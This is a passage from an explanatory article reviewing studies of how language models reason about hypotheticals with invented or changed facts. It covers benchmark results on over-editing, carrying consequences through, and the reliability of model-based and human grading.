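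The replacements had to follow rules that kept each text coherent. For example, if a passage about an accident listed fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and people needed plausible lifespans. An AI system drafted the rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked its work and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

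All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The next table gives five of the models' scores on all types of question, including questions whose answers stay the same and questions the text doesn't answer.

| Model | Real details | Invented details | Errors with invented details, relative to real |
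|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 times |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 times |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 times |

Few of the wrong answers on the reasoning questions appear to come from models answering about the real Apollo programme instead of the invented one. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of them matched the correct answer for the original text. The models seem to reason better about familiar material even when they aren't recalling the answer, but the study doesn't establish why. Invented names might be harder to keep track of, in which case part of the gap doesn't come from contradicting what a model learned.

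Another experiment in the study is closer to a hypothetical. The researchers replaced only some of the details, so a text might still be recognisably about the Apollo programme but get some facts wrong. As they replaced more details, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, accuracy should have been lowest when every detail was invented. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that mixed texts cause an additional difficulty because their claims about familiar things conflict with what the model has learned.

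Most hypotheticals combine a changed fact with real ones. To answer a question about a lower Everest, a model still needs much of what it knows about Everest, Nepal and K2. A test with a wholly invented mountain range would be easier to control, but would probably underestimate how hard it is for models to follow a premise that contradicts what they learned.

### Real questions with invented answers

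Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, kept real questions and changed the evidence. One question of the type they used is "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" To answer from documents, a model has to find the distributor and then that company's founder. But models can sometimes give the right name from memory, so Yun and colleagues rewrote the documents to make each step lead to an invented answer. For this question, the film would keep its title but have an invented distributor with an invented founder. They told the models to answer only from the documents.

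They compared how two models did on the original and rewritten documents. They then added misleading paragraphs that start out like the correct chain of evidence but lead to a wrong answer. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly.

| Documents supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.08% | 34.96% |
| Rewritten with invented answers | 50.86% | 24.77% |
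| Rewritten, with misleading paragraphs added | 47.74% | 19.30% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 8 points lower when the answers were invented, and the smaller Qwen model scored about 10 points lower. The zeros in the last row confirm that neither model could have remembered the invented answers.

These results need some caution because the original documents came from Wikipedia while a language model wrote the replacements, so the two sets may also differ in how clearly they state the evidence. The paper's main results also list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 44.27% on what appears to be the same full test, 3.5 points lower than the figure in the table. That gap is as large as the apparent effect of the misleading paragraphs on this model, though smaller than the effect of the invented answers.

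Yun and colleagues also report much larger drops between three older collections of questions and their own, CRiT-QA. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.62% on one of the older collections and 40.25% on CRiT-QA. The researchers say this isn't a strict comparison, because the collections differ in structure. The drop of 8 to 10 points between original and rewritten documents is a better estimate of the effect of contradicting what a model knows.

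Accuracy also fell on longer chains of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 44% of two-step questions correctly and 31% of four-step questions. The four-step questions also came with more misleading paragraphs, so the drop does not by itself show that models depart from a premise more often in long chains. CounterLogic, which could lengthen an argument without adding misleading paragraphs, found little change in the gap as arguments grew longer.

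### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

Reasoning models give more correct answers, but the gap between scores with real details and scores with invented ones has not clearly shrunk. The best direct comparison comes from MemoReason, which tested two versions of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B. One answers directly, and the other was trained to reason step by step. On reasoning questions, the reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher with real details and 12.6 points higher with invented ones, so the gap grew by 2.4 points.

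Tighidet and colleagues also varied how much GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering. The gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 points at medium and high effort, but the differences between these gaps were not statistically significant. Raising the effort from medium to high made the model slightly less accurate on both real and invented details.

The studies of logic and causation had similar results. In CounterLogic the gap appeared in every model, including o3-mini, and GPT-5 (Thinking) seems to have done little better than chance when a causal premise contradicted its knowledge. But GPT-5 almost always recognised an irrelevant premise, and reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o on Gao and colleagues' causal questions, such as the one about the Tokyo Olympics.

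These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model notice that a premise is relevant to a question, as the Olympics question requires. In MemoReason, the text already contains the relevant facts, so the model has less to notice. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of question.

The older results also don't show that newer models have made steady progress. GPT-4 lost 16 points in 2023 when its premises contradicted common sense, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 8 in 2026 when it had to reason about invented details, but the two tests are too different to compare. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same questions. MemoReason gives the same questions to models of different strengths, and the strongest ones tend to have the largest *relative* increase in errors when the details are invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes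 on 4.3% of the questions about real details and 7.7% of those about invented ones. It is still the most accurate of the nine models on both, but more than two fifths of its mistakes on invented details would not have occurred at its error rate on real ones. Newer models have since replaced it, and a test of them should report the relative increase as well as the gap in points, since the gap can shrink just because a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind.

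## Do models leave unaffected facts alone?

A model can follow a supposition and still spoil the answer by changing too much. For example, when asked to suppose that Everest is lower, it might lower K2 too for no reason. A single question that depends on the premise won't reveal this. Researchers have instead asked models to rewrite a short text with a given change, then checked which of the original facts stayed the same.

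### Endings that copy too much

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) introduced an early test of this kind, TimeTravel, which contains 29,849 rewrites of five-sentence stories. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater would suit him better than the cape, but he should still love Halloween.

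Lianhui Qin and colleagues, who created TimeTravel, asked people to rate from 1 to 3 how well each rewritten ending kept to the original plot and how well it fit the new second sentence. The researchers also computed BLEU, a standard score based on the word sequences a text shares with reference answers.

| Source of the ending | Keeps the plot | Respects the change | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, which saw only the new opening | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
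| GPT, trained on human rewrites | 2.7 | 1.5 | 80.1 |
| People | 2.5 | 2.5 | 65.1 |

The trained model got a better BLEU score than the people did, mainly by copying. A good rewrite keeps most of the original ending's words, so a copy of the original scores well even though it misses the few words that have to change. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with the ratings for keeping the plot and at −0.18 with the ratings for respecting the change. *Back to the Future* (2020) explains that models trained on the human rewrites optimise the easier of the task's two goals and produce endings too similar to the originals.

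One of the trained models was given a story in which Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises and plays the best game of his life. When the second sentence was changed so that Rob was learning the guitar instead, the model wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song" and then played the best song of his life.

Word overlap still misleads with newer models. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, give the example of Julie, who scores the winning goal in the original story but watches from the stands in the new version. In one attempt, GPT-4o had a teammate score while Julie cheered. In another, with a worked example in the prompt, it gave Julie the ball, had the shot miss and ended the game in a tie. The second ending is plainly worse, but it scored higher on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap (66.7 versus 58.2).

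Girard and Piccardi propose scoring an ending by its similarity to the correct rewrite minus its similarity to the original ending, so that copying the original no longer scores well. This is an improvement, but it still penalises valid endings worded differently from the correct rewrite. They also noticed that GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, tended to add details that came from neither the original ending nor the new event.

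The alternative is to ask people, who don't always agree either. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 200 TimeTravel endings without knowing who or what had written them. They consistently preferred the human endings to those of three small models. But they disagreed about a story in which Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One rater found this illogical because Evan can't afford anything. Another assumed that he had forgotten only the money for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. The story doesn't mention any other cash, so the two raters filled in a background fact differently.

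TimeTravel also tests only half of the problem, because models rewrite just the sentences after the change and can't alter what came before it.

### The comet and the badminton court

Raghavan and colleagues, at Columbia University, designed CoBe to test both directions. It has 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words, on subjects from medicine to the arts. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, used language models to produce variations, and checked the results. Each scenario comes with three versions of the request:

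- "Rewrite the original text, based on what would have happened instead had..."
- "Based on the preceding text, rewrite the scenario to reflect what happens if..."
- "Rewrite the above passage to illustrate what would have occurred had..."

CoBe checks each answer against a list of facts that should stay and a list of facts that should change, rather than against a reference answer, so many different answers can pass. In one scenario, Lisa reads a thick novel with a paper bookmark while she waits for a delayed flight. When asked what would have happened if she had watched a film on her laptop instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave three versions. All three removed the bookmark and kept the delay, and CoBe counted the answer as correct.

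A rewrite can fail in five ways.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes something that isn't downstream | A driver's choice of music clears the sky |
| Leaves something downstream unchanged | Rain cancels a badminton practice because "the court was too wet" |
| Uses the wrong connecting word | "Due to" a heatwave, the server room stays cool |
| Moves a quantity the wrong way | A film comes out online as well as in cinemas, and its box office takings rise |
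| Changes an unstated fact | A woman walking east at 6 pm has the setting sun in front of her |

In one example, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. On the night of a rare comet he drives in silence, and by the time he has set up his equipment, thick clouds hide the comet. If he had listened to classical music, the clouds should still have come. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead described a clear sky and a brilliant view of the comet.

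Nothing in the text suggests that Vance plays music only when the forecast is good, so Gemini's version is hard to defend as backtracking. The clouds also rolled in after he had chosen to drive in silence. Raghavan and colleagues present the scenario as a test of diagnosing a bad outcome, and Gemini's version would mislead someone trying to find out why Vance missed the comet.

A model should not hold every fact fixed. Suppose Timmy's football practice is cancelled because rain has made the field too wet. If a user asks what would have happened had he been scheduled for badminton, the model should keep the rain but drop the cancellation, since people usually play badminton indoors. A model that answers that practice is cancelled because the court is wet has held too many facts fixed. The text doesn't mention an indoor court, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge of where badminton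 is played.

The scenario about the surgeon and the fractured femur, where Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture, also tests how a model continues the story. The expected rewrite ends with baffled staff taking the surgeon's choice of physiotherapy to the hospital's medical board. In Claude's version, the staff simply processed the referral.

### Scores near 50%

Raghavan and colleagues tested eight models and averaged each model's results over the three phrasings.

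| Model | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.6% |

All the models over-edited, changing facts that weren't downstream of the supposition, more often than they left downstream facts unchanged or used the wrong connecting word. GPT-5.4-Pro was better than average at leaving unaffected facts alone but had more trouble with quantities than the other two leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 handled quantities well but had trouble keeping unstated facts fixed.

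A rewrite has to pass every check that applies to its scenario, usually at least three, so GPT-5.4-Pro's score of 55.7% doesn't mean it got nearly half the facts wrong. If the checks were independent, a model that passed each of three checks 82% of the time would pass all three only about 55% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.55).

No one seems to have published scores for the newer models that have replaced the three leading ones. There also seems to be no published reply to the paper, although there is much to discuss about its scoring.

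### How strict is the judge?

Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the answers, including its own. It showed no obvious favouritism, since its answers ranked below those of the other two leading models. But it was instructed to fail a rewrite if a fact that should stay was "missing or changed". In a scenario that mentions a gymnast's red leotard, a rewrite would fail whether it left out the leotard or made it blue. Omitting a detail may be a fault, but it is different from inventing a new fact, and CoBe's figures for over-editing combine the two.

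To check the judge, Raghavan and colleagues asked three experts to rate 100 answers from one of the models. All three agreed on 65 of the answers. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then compared the judge's ratings with the experts' majority vote, which they treated as correct.

The judge disagreed with the majority of experts on 23 answers, rejecting 21 that the experts accepted and accepting 2 that they rejected. Its precision, the share of the answers it accepted that the experts also accepted, was 95.8%. This implies that both accepted 46 answers, because 46 / (46 + 2) = 95.8%. Its recall, the share of the experts' accepted answers that it also accepted, is then 46 / (46 + 21) = 68.7%, which matches the paper. Both rejected the other 31 answers.

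| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The experts accepted 67 of the 100 answers, and the judge accepted 48. With a sample this small, the true gap could be from about 10 to 28 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the observed difference.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the experts would accept 46 in 48 of the answers that the judge passed, and 21 in 52 of those it failed, whichever model wrote them. GPT-5.4-Pro's score would then be

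0.557 × 46/48 + 0.443 × 21/52 = 0.534 + 0.179 = 71%.

By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 would score 69% and Gemma-27B 67%. These figures are only illustrative, because the sample came from a single unnamed model and the judge may be stricter with some models than others.

The experts may also have been too lenient. Raghavan and colleagues looked at the disagreements and found that many involved either specialist knowledge, such as how a chemical reaction goes with and without a catalyst, or misplaced connecting words. They think the judge was often right in these cases. If so, the true share of valid answers lies between the judge's figure and the experts'.

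The researchers also argue that the judge is more reliable than people, because its kappa with the majority vote was 0.55 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.50. This comparison favours the judge, since a majority vote is steadier than any one person's opinion. When they compared the judge with each expert separately, the kappas averaged 0.46, lower than the average of 0.52 between pairs of experts.

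We can't tell from the experts' votes whether people think backtracking is a mistake, because the instructions described it as one. In one of the two worked examples, a hawk spots a mouse thanks to clear skies, so a wolf goes hungry. The experts were to suppose that the wolf had found food. The example marks a rewrite with cloudy skies as wrong because it "changes prior events".

### Faulty wiring and an excellent evening

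One CoBe scenario is a single sentence about an event where faulty wiring distorted the sound, the seats were uncomfortable and the audience had a terrible time. CoBe asks the model to rewrite it as if the audience had an excellent time. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the venue proper wiring, crystal-clear sound and comfortable seats. CoBe marked this wrong. The expected answer keeps the faulty wiring, distorted sound and uncomfortable seats, and says the audience had an excellent time anyway.

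The expected answer comes from intervening on the audience's experience. Claude's answer matches backtracking, since it keeps the rule that bad sound and hard seats spoil an evening and changes the sound and the seats. *Transporting the Past* (2026) treats backtracking as a complementary way to interpret counterfactuals, suited to explaining outcomes in retrospect. A venue manager who asks what an excellent evening would have looked like may well want this kind of answer, because being told that the audience somehow enjoyed the distortion would teach the manager very little.

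Other scenarios have the same form. In one, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the steel fractures in the forge. When asked what would have happened if it had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content. The expected answer keeps the steel brittle and has it survive. In another, Alonso is bad at backgammon but wins because he rolls good dice. When asked to suppose that he had been good at the game and lost, Claude had him roll bad dice. In the expected answer, he is skilled and rolls good dice but still loses, and the researchers' notes suggest that he might have met a brilliant opponent. But this opponent isn't in the original text either, so their explanation also needs a new fact.

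Raghavan and colleagues give two main arguments for counting such changes as errors. First, they argue that "would have" naturally calls for an intervention, citing the contrast between the two sentences about Oswald. Second, they note that scores hardly varied across the three phrasings. They conclude that the models lack counterfactual reasoning and didn't simply misread the request.

The argument from grammar is too weak. "Would have" signals that we should imagine Oswald hadn't fired, instead of wondering who did. It doesn't signal that we should keep the causes of the supposed event fixed, because backtracking uses the same words: "If Jim had asked Jack for help, there would have been no quarrel." Also, one of CoBe's three phrasings uses "what happens if", and a printed example reads "Edit the text so it reflects abundant parking all morning."

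Lewis's view that we normally keep the past fixed gives the researchers better support. But he also allowed a short transition before the hypothetical event, such as a few extra neurons firing before Nixon presses the button. It is much harder to think of a small, late change that would make an audience love a show with distorted sound and bad seats. Fixing the sound shortly before the show seems at least as small a change as altering everyone's taste.

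The stable scores across phrasings are weak evidence too. They show that the models interpret the requests consistently, but not that they interpret them as the researchers intended. All three phrasings word the supposition almost identically and don't mention its causes, so a model that backtracks in response to one will probably do so in response to all three. A better test would add "without changing anything that happened earlier" to half of the requests. If the models then left the wiring alone, the original wording was ambiguous. If they still repaired it, they failed to follow a clear instruction. Sloman and Lagnado found a similar shift in people, who held a component's causes fixed more often when told that something had "prevented" it from operating.

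*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the other argument for holding causes fixed, which is that changes in the background hide the effect of a decision. This is a good reason to keep the clouds over Professor Vance, since the question is whether the music would have made a difference. It's also a good reason to keep the fracture if the user wants to see what follows from a bad recommendation.

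It gives little reason to keep the faulty wiring, though. The audience's experience is the last event in the scenario, so it has no later effects to isolate. That leaves only whether the model keeps the causes, and the two readings disagree about whether it should. Repairing the wiring is better described as choosing a backtracking reading than as making a mistake. The model could still have been more helpful by saying what it had changed, or by offering both versions, as Gemini did for Lisa and her laptop.

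This doesn't excuse all of the over-editing that CoBe found. Clearing the sky for Vance is an error on any sensible reading of that text, and removing the fracture is an error once the purpose is known. Raghavan and colleagues don't report how many of their scenarios suppose an effect and how many suppose a cause, so we can't tell how much backtracking lowered the scores. Separate scores for the two groups would settle much of the dispute. They might also explain why Gemma-27B came within 4 points of Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers take the small gap as a sign that larger models are little better at counterfactual reasoning, but the scores would also be close if a fixed share of the scenarios depended on a reading that most models don't choose, because greater ability wouldn't help with those.

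### When the causes are in doubt

Some of CoBe's expected answers are questionable even if we accept interventions as the only correct reading, because people can disagree about what causes what. In the parking scenario, the narrator goes to a temple for a morning ceremony, someone mentions that nearby parking fills up early, and the narrator leaves home before sunrise. When asked to make parking plentiful, GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. CoBe marked this wrong on the grounds that a morning ceremony requires an early start regardless of parking.

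Most readers would probably assume that the narrator left before sunrise because of the parking, since it is otherwise unclear why the text mentions it. If so, the departure time depends on the parking, and GPT-5.4-Pro was right to change it. But the text doesn't give the narrator's reason, so the scenario tests whether a model's guess about it matches the researchers'.

The example of the gymnast in the red leotard has a different problem. She holds a strenuous position on the rings for 4 seconds, lands the dismount and gets a cheer. The user asks the model to suppose that she had held it for 3 minutes. According to the researchers' notes, the world record is around 40 seconds, so they expect her to tear a muscle and collapse in front of a horrified crowd. Gemini 3.1 Pro described an impossible feat, a perfect dismount and an astonished crowd, and failed. The expected answer assumes that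 she has superhuman strength for 3 minutes and then loses it, but if her body could manage the hold, it could presumably manage the dismount as well.

### Other signs of over-editing

Researchers also find excessive changes when they ask models to explain their own decisions. Suppose a model judges that a patient is at high risk of a disease, and explains that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Researchers can check this claim by giving the model the changed details in a fresh conversation and seeing whether its prediction changes to low risk.

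*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when the leading models changed an input to flip their own prediction, they almost always succeeded but usually changed much more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models generally changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. So telling a model to change less can replace one error with another. This task differs from an ordinary hypothetical because the model chooses the supposition itself and has to predict its own behaviour.

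The size of a change is a crude measure, since a short edit can alter a fact that matters and a long one may be necessary. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures where the changes fall. People mark the parts of a text that bear on the decision, and the researchers calculate what share of the model's edits fall on those parts. A similar measure for hypotheticals would count the edits to facts that depend on the supposition.

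*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) comes close to measuring whether models leave unaffected facts alone. It uses synthetic research papers in which one fact changes, such as the number of documents in a dataset. A program generates each paper from a list of facts, so it can record which sentences depend on the changed fact. The *collateral damage rate* is the share of sentences that don't depend on the changed fact but are damaged by a model's revision. This rate would measure over-editing directly, but the results Kruthof reports for language models are about the sentences that should change.

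In a pilot with 64 sentences, Kruthof and an outside rater almost always agreed on whether a revision had updated a sentence (kappa 0.90). They agreed no better than chance on whether the sentence *should* have changed (kappa −0.04). The low kappa may exaggerate their disagreement, because kappa can be close to zero when both raters give the same answer to nearly every item.

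## Do models carry the consequences through?

If a user supposes that Everest is 1,000 metres lower, a model should keep K2's height fixed but conclude that K2 is now the world's highest mountain. In CoBe, models failed to update facts that depended on the change less often than they altered facts that should have stayed the same. But CoBe's scenarios are short, and a supposition about smartphones or a war can have consequences that take many steps to work out.

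### What follows from an edited fact

In 2023, two groups tested short chains of consequences, mostly on models whose weights they had edited. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that a new fact requires its *ripple effects*. For example, adding the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son requires adding that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

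| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas now has Prince as a sibling |
| Facts about the new person | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's |
| Questions that lead to the edited fact | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Other names for the same person | Prince Rogers Nelson has the same new brother |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
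| Facts the edit shouldn't affect | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues compared three ways of editing a model's weights with stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", which is much like asking a hypothetical. The prompt worked better. Editing the weights gave average scores of 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. GPT-3, which they tested only with the prompt, scored 78% to 90%. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, so gaps in its knowledge don't lower these scores.

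GPT-3 did worst on logical consequences, with scores from 31% to 69%. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined to answer 49, with replies such as "unknown". That reply is sometimes acceptable. If Nicholas were Prince's brother, the two would presumably have the same mother, but she could be either Prince's actual mother or Nicholas's. In RippleEdits, the expected answer is Prince's mother, although the supposition leaves this as open as Obama's nationality in the example from Hase and colleagues.

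*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. In one item, the suppositions are that James Watt created the film *WALL-E* and that the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing, and the question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. To answer "Beijing", a model has to use both suppositions and recall that Watt worked for the university. GPT-J, a small model, answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly. After its weights were edited with one method, it could repeat 96% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7% of the questions that depended on them.

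Zhong and colleagues got better results by keeping the new facts in a list outside the model. The model splits a question into simpler ones and drafts an answer to each. It then looks up the most relevant fact on the list and corrects the draft if it conflicts with that fact. When the list held only one item's facts, GPT-3.5 answered 52% of the counterfactual questions and 91% of those about real updates, such as a new prime minister. The gap doesn't show that false facts are harder to use than true ones, because the counterfactual items could involve up to four changes and the real ones only one. The researchers also used a different version of GPT-3.5 for each set.

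Later work has improved on the early editing methods. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models on stories that put a new fact in context, and on questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. This substantially improved multi-step answers in two larger models. But nobody would retrain a model to answer a single what-if question, so the results for prompts are more relevant here.

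### Chains of made-up events

A model could get the *WALL-E* question wrong simply because it doesn't know where Watt worked. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, avoids this problem by stating the causal relations in the prompt and giving the events nonsense names. A short question might read: "Kelp causes Ziklo. Ziklo causes Blim. Ziklo and Blim together cause Trasp. Would Trasp occur if Kelp did not?" The expected answer is no. The 1,200 actual questions have five to nine events each, and half of the answers are yes. Some questions change two events at once, and others add an observation or a second supposition that builds on the first.

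The 2026 paper tested models from 2024 and earlier, and most did no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 53% and DeepSeek-V3 52%. On four of the five types of question, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues then used a prompt that tells the model to write out the causal graph and the known values before answering. They describe the improvement as minimal for most models, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each gained more than 20 points. In 86% of the remaining errors, the model had identified the causal relations correctly but made a mistake working out what followed from them.

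Wang and colleagues later ran CounterBench on six newer models, which scored between 77% (Qwen3-Max) and 86% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). These scores are surprisingly low, since the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash had reached 90% when prompted to trace each consequence and check its reasoning backwards. The expected answers assume that nothing happens without its listed causes, but the newer models may have interpreted some questions differently. For example, "Kelp causes Ziklo" doesn't rule out other causes of Ziklo, so a careful reader could reply that Ziklo, and therefore Trasp, might have occurred anyway.

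### The step where models fail

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the work into steps to see which ones models find difficult. They give the example of a student from a low-income family who gets no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with tutoring? A model has four tasks:

1. Identify the relevant facts: the tutoring, the family's income, the hours of study and the exam score.
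2. Work out which of these affect which.
3. Recognise that the question changes the tutoring.
4. Infer the new hours of study and the new score. In the example, the student studies 9 hours and scores 85.

Yang and colleagues prepared 11 existing datasets in this form, covering text, images, arithmetic and code. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before each new task, they gave the models the correct results of the earlier ones, so a mistake in drawing the causal graph, for instance, couldn't affect the final answer.

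The models usually identified the change and drew the graph well. They were worse at inferring the consequences, even when given the correct graph. The researchers scored these answers with F1, which falls when a model misses a correct item or adds a wrong one. Across the datasets, GPT-5 scored 75 to 92 out of 100 for the intermediate consequence (the hours of study in the example) and 69 to 88 for the final outcome. In every dataset, every model scored lower on the final outcome than on the intermediate consequence.

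This agrees with CounterBench's finding that most errors occur in the inference. The contrast with the graph task is less informative than it looks, because the graphs all follow one standard pattern and a model can draw them by applying a rule. Some of the intermediate answers are also debatable. In one example, a person running a marathon collapses, and the expected intermediate answer is dehydration. When a model explored several lines of reasoning and answered "overexertion", the researchers attributed this to overthinking. But nothing in the example favours dehydration, so the scores probably understate how often the models reasoned sensibly.

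### Judging a history that never happened

Many what-if questions have no answer key. Political scientists faced this problem long before it arose for language models. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for telling good historical counterfactuals from bad ones in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Virmajoki (2020) goes through all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*.

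Tetlock and Belkin illustrate cotenability with a claim by the economic historian Robert Fogel. He argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. The table extends this example to the other criteria.

| Criterion | Applied to the railways |
|---|---|
| Clarity: specify what changes and which outcome is in question | No railways at any time in the century; the outcome is economic growth up to 1900 |
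| Cotenability: the principles that link the change to the outcome must fit with the change and with each other | A theory that predicts an early motor car must explain why nobody built railways |
| Minimal rewriting: alter as few well-established facts as possible | Keep the steam engine, because without it there would be no steamboats either |
| Consistency with established theory | When transport costs more, remote farms sell less to the cities |
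| Consistency with established statistics | Use what it actually cost to send goods by canal and wagon |
| Projectability: the principles must have implications that we can test elsewhere | If canals were nearly as good, regions that got railways late should not have fallen far behind |

The entry on cotenability comes from a criticism by the philosopher Jon Elster. One could support Fogel's claim by arguing that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner without railways. Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts the car decades early should also predict the railway.

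This objection works if the supposition is that nobody managed to invent railways. But if the states had refused to let anyone build them, inventors might well have turned to road vehicles. Virmajoki makes the related point that we should change the supposed fact by intervention and keep our theories as they are. For example, suppose the number of bacteria in a dish doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This is clearly true, even though the doubling rule implies that there could not have been 8,000 at that time.

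Virmajoki also doubts that we must always rewrite as little history as possible, because a far-fetched change can show what caused what. The rule is useful mainly because we have little evidence about worlds very different from ours. It also matters when the aim is to show that an event could easily have turned out differently.

Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that scholars of every school could find counterfactuals to support their own theories. Virmajoki is less worried and suggests setting out the possible histories that each theory allows. A model could do the same when historians disagree, as long as it explains which theory each version relies on.

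### Turning answers into graphs

Wang and colleagues wanted to grade long answers without deciding in advance what the outcome should be. They asked, for example, what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions, chosen from 611 candidates they gathered from sites such as xkcd's *What If?*, Quora and AlternateHistory. About half concern science and technology, and the rest are about history and society or combine the two areas.

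GPT-5.4 graded every answer in two ways. For the *process score*, it split the answer into separate claims and recorded how the text connects them. This produces a graph in which arrows run from one claim to another. GPT-5.4 then took each arrow that stands for a causal link and decided whether the answer explicitly supports it:

process score = supported causal links / all causal links

For the *rubric score*, it rated the answer from 1 to 10 on several requirements written for that question, such as covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two scores, both expressed as percentages.

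Wang and colleagues print an answer to the question of what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. It predicts a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's status after the war. It also predicts that women's deaths in combat would have led to an earlier debate about their rights as citizens. GPT-5.4 rated the answer 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on five requirements, for a rubric score of 25 out of 50, or 50%.

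The answer got the 3 because it didn't explain what earlier change would have led the country to accept women as combat pilots. The user hadn't asked for that explanation. Requiring one rewards backtracking, which CoBe counts as an error, so a model that always or never backtracks will lose marks on one of the two tests.

The next table gives the results for six models. Its last two columns cover only weak answers, those with a final score below 60.

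| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score | Weak answers with a causal gap | Weak answers with premise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 49.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 60.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 70.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 59.9% | 38.8% |
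| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 66.5% | 38.6% |

A *causal gap* is a causal link that the answer doesn't support, or a missing step between two claims. Wang and colleagues use *premise drift* for any departure from the premise, so their figures may include answers that ignored it from the start. Still, for every model except GPT-5.5, at least three in ten weak answers departed from the premise. Newer models have since replaced the three leading models.

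Causal gaps were the most common fault in every model's weak answers, partly because of the scoring method. Unsupported links lower the process score, and a low process score makes an answer more likely to count as weak.

All six models got higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5's process scores were 72.8 and 57.4, though its rubric scores for the two areas were only 2 points apart. GPT-5.5 covered the required points about equally well in both areas, but GPT-5.4 rated the causal links in its historical answers as less explicitly supported.

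### How much do the scores mean?

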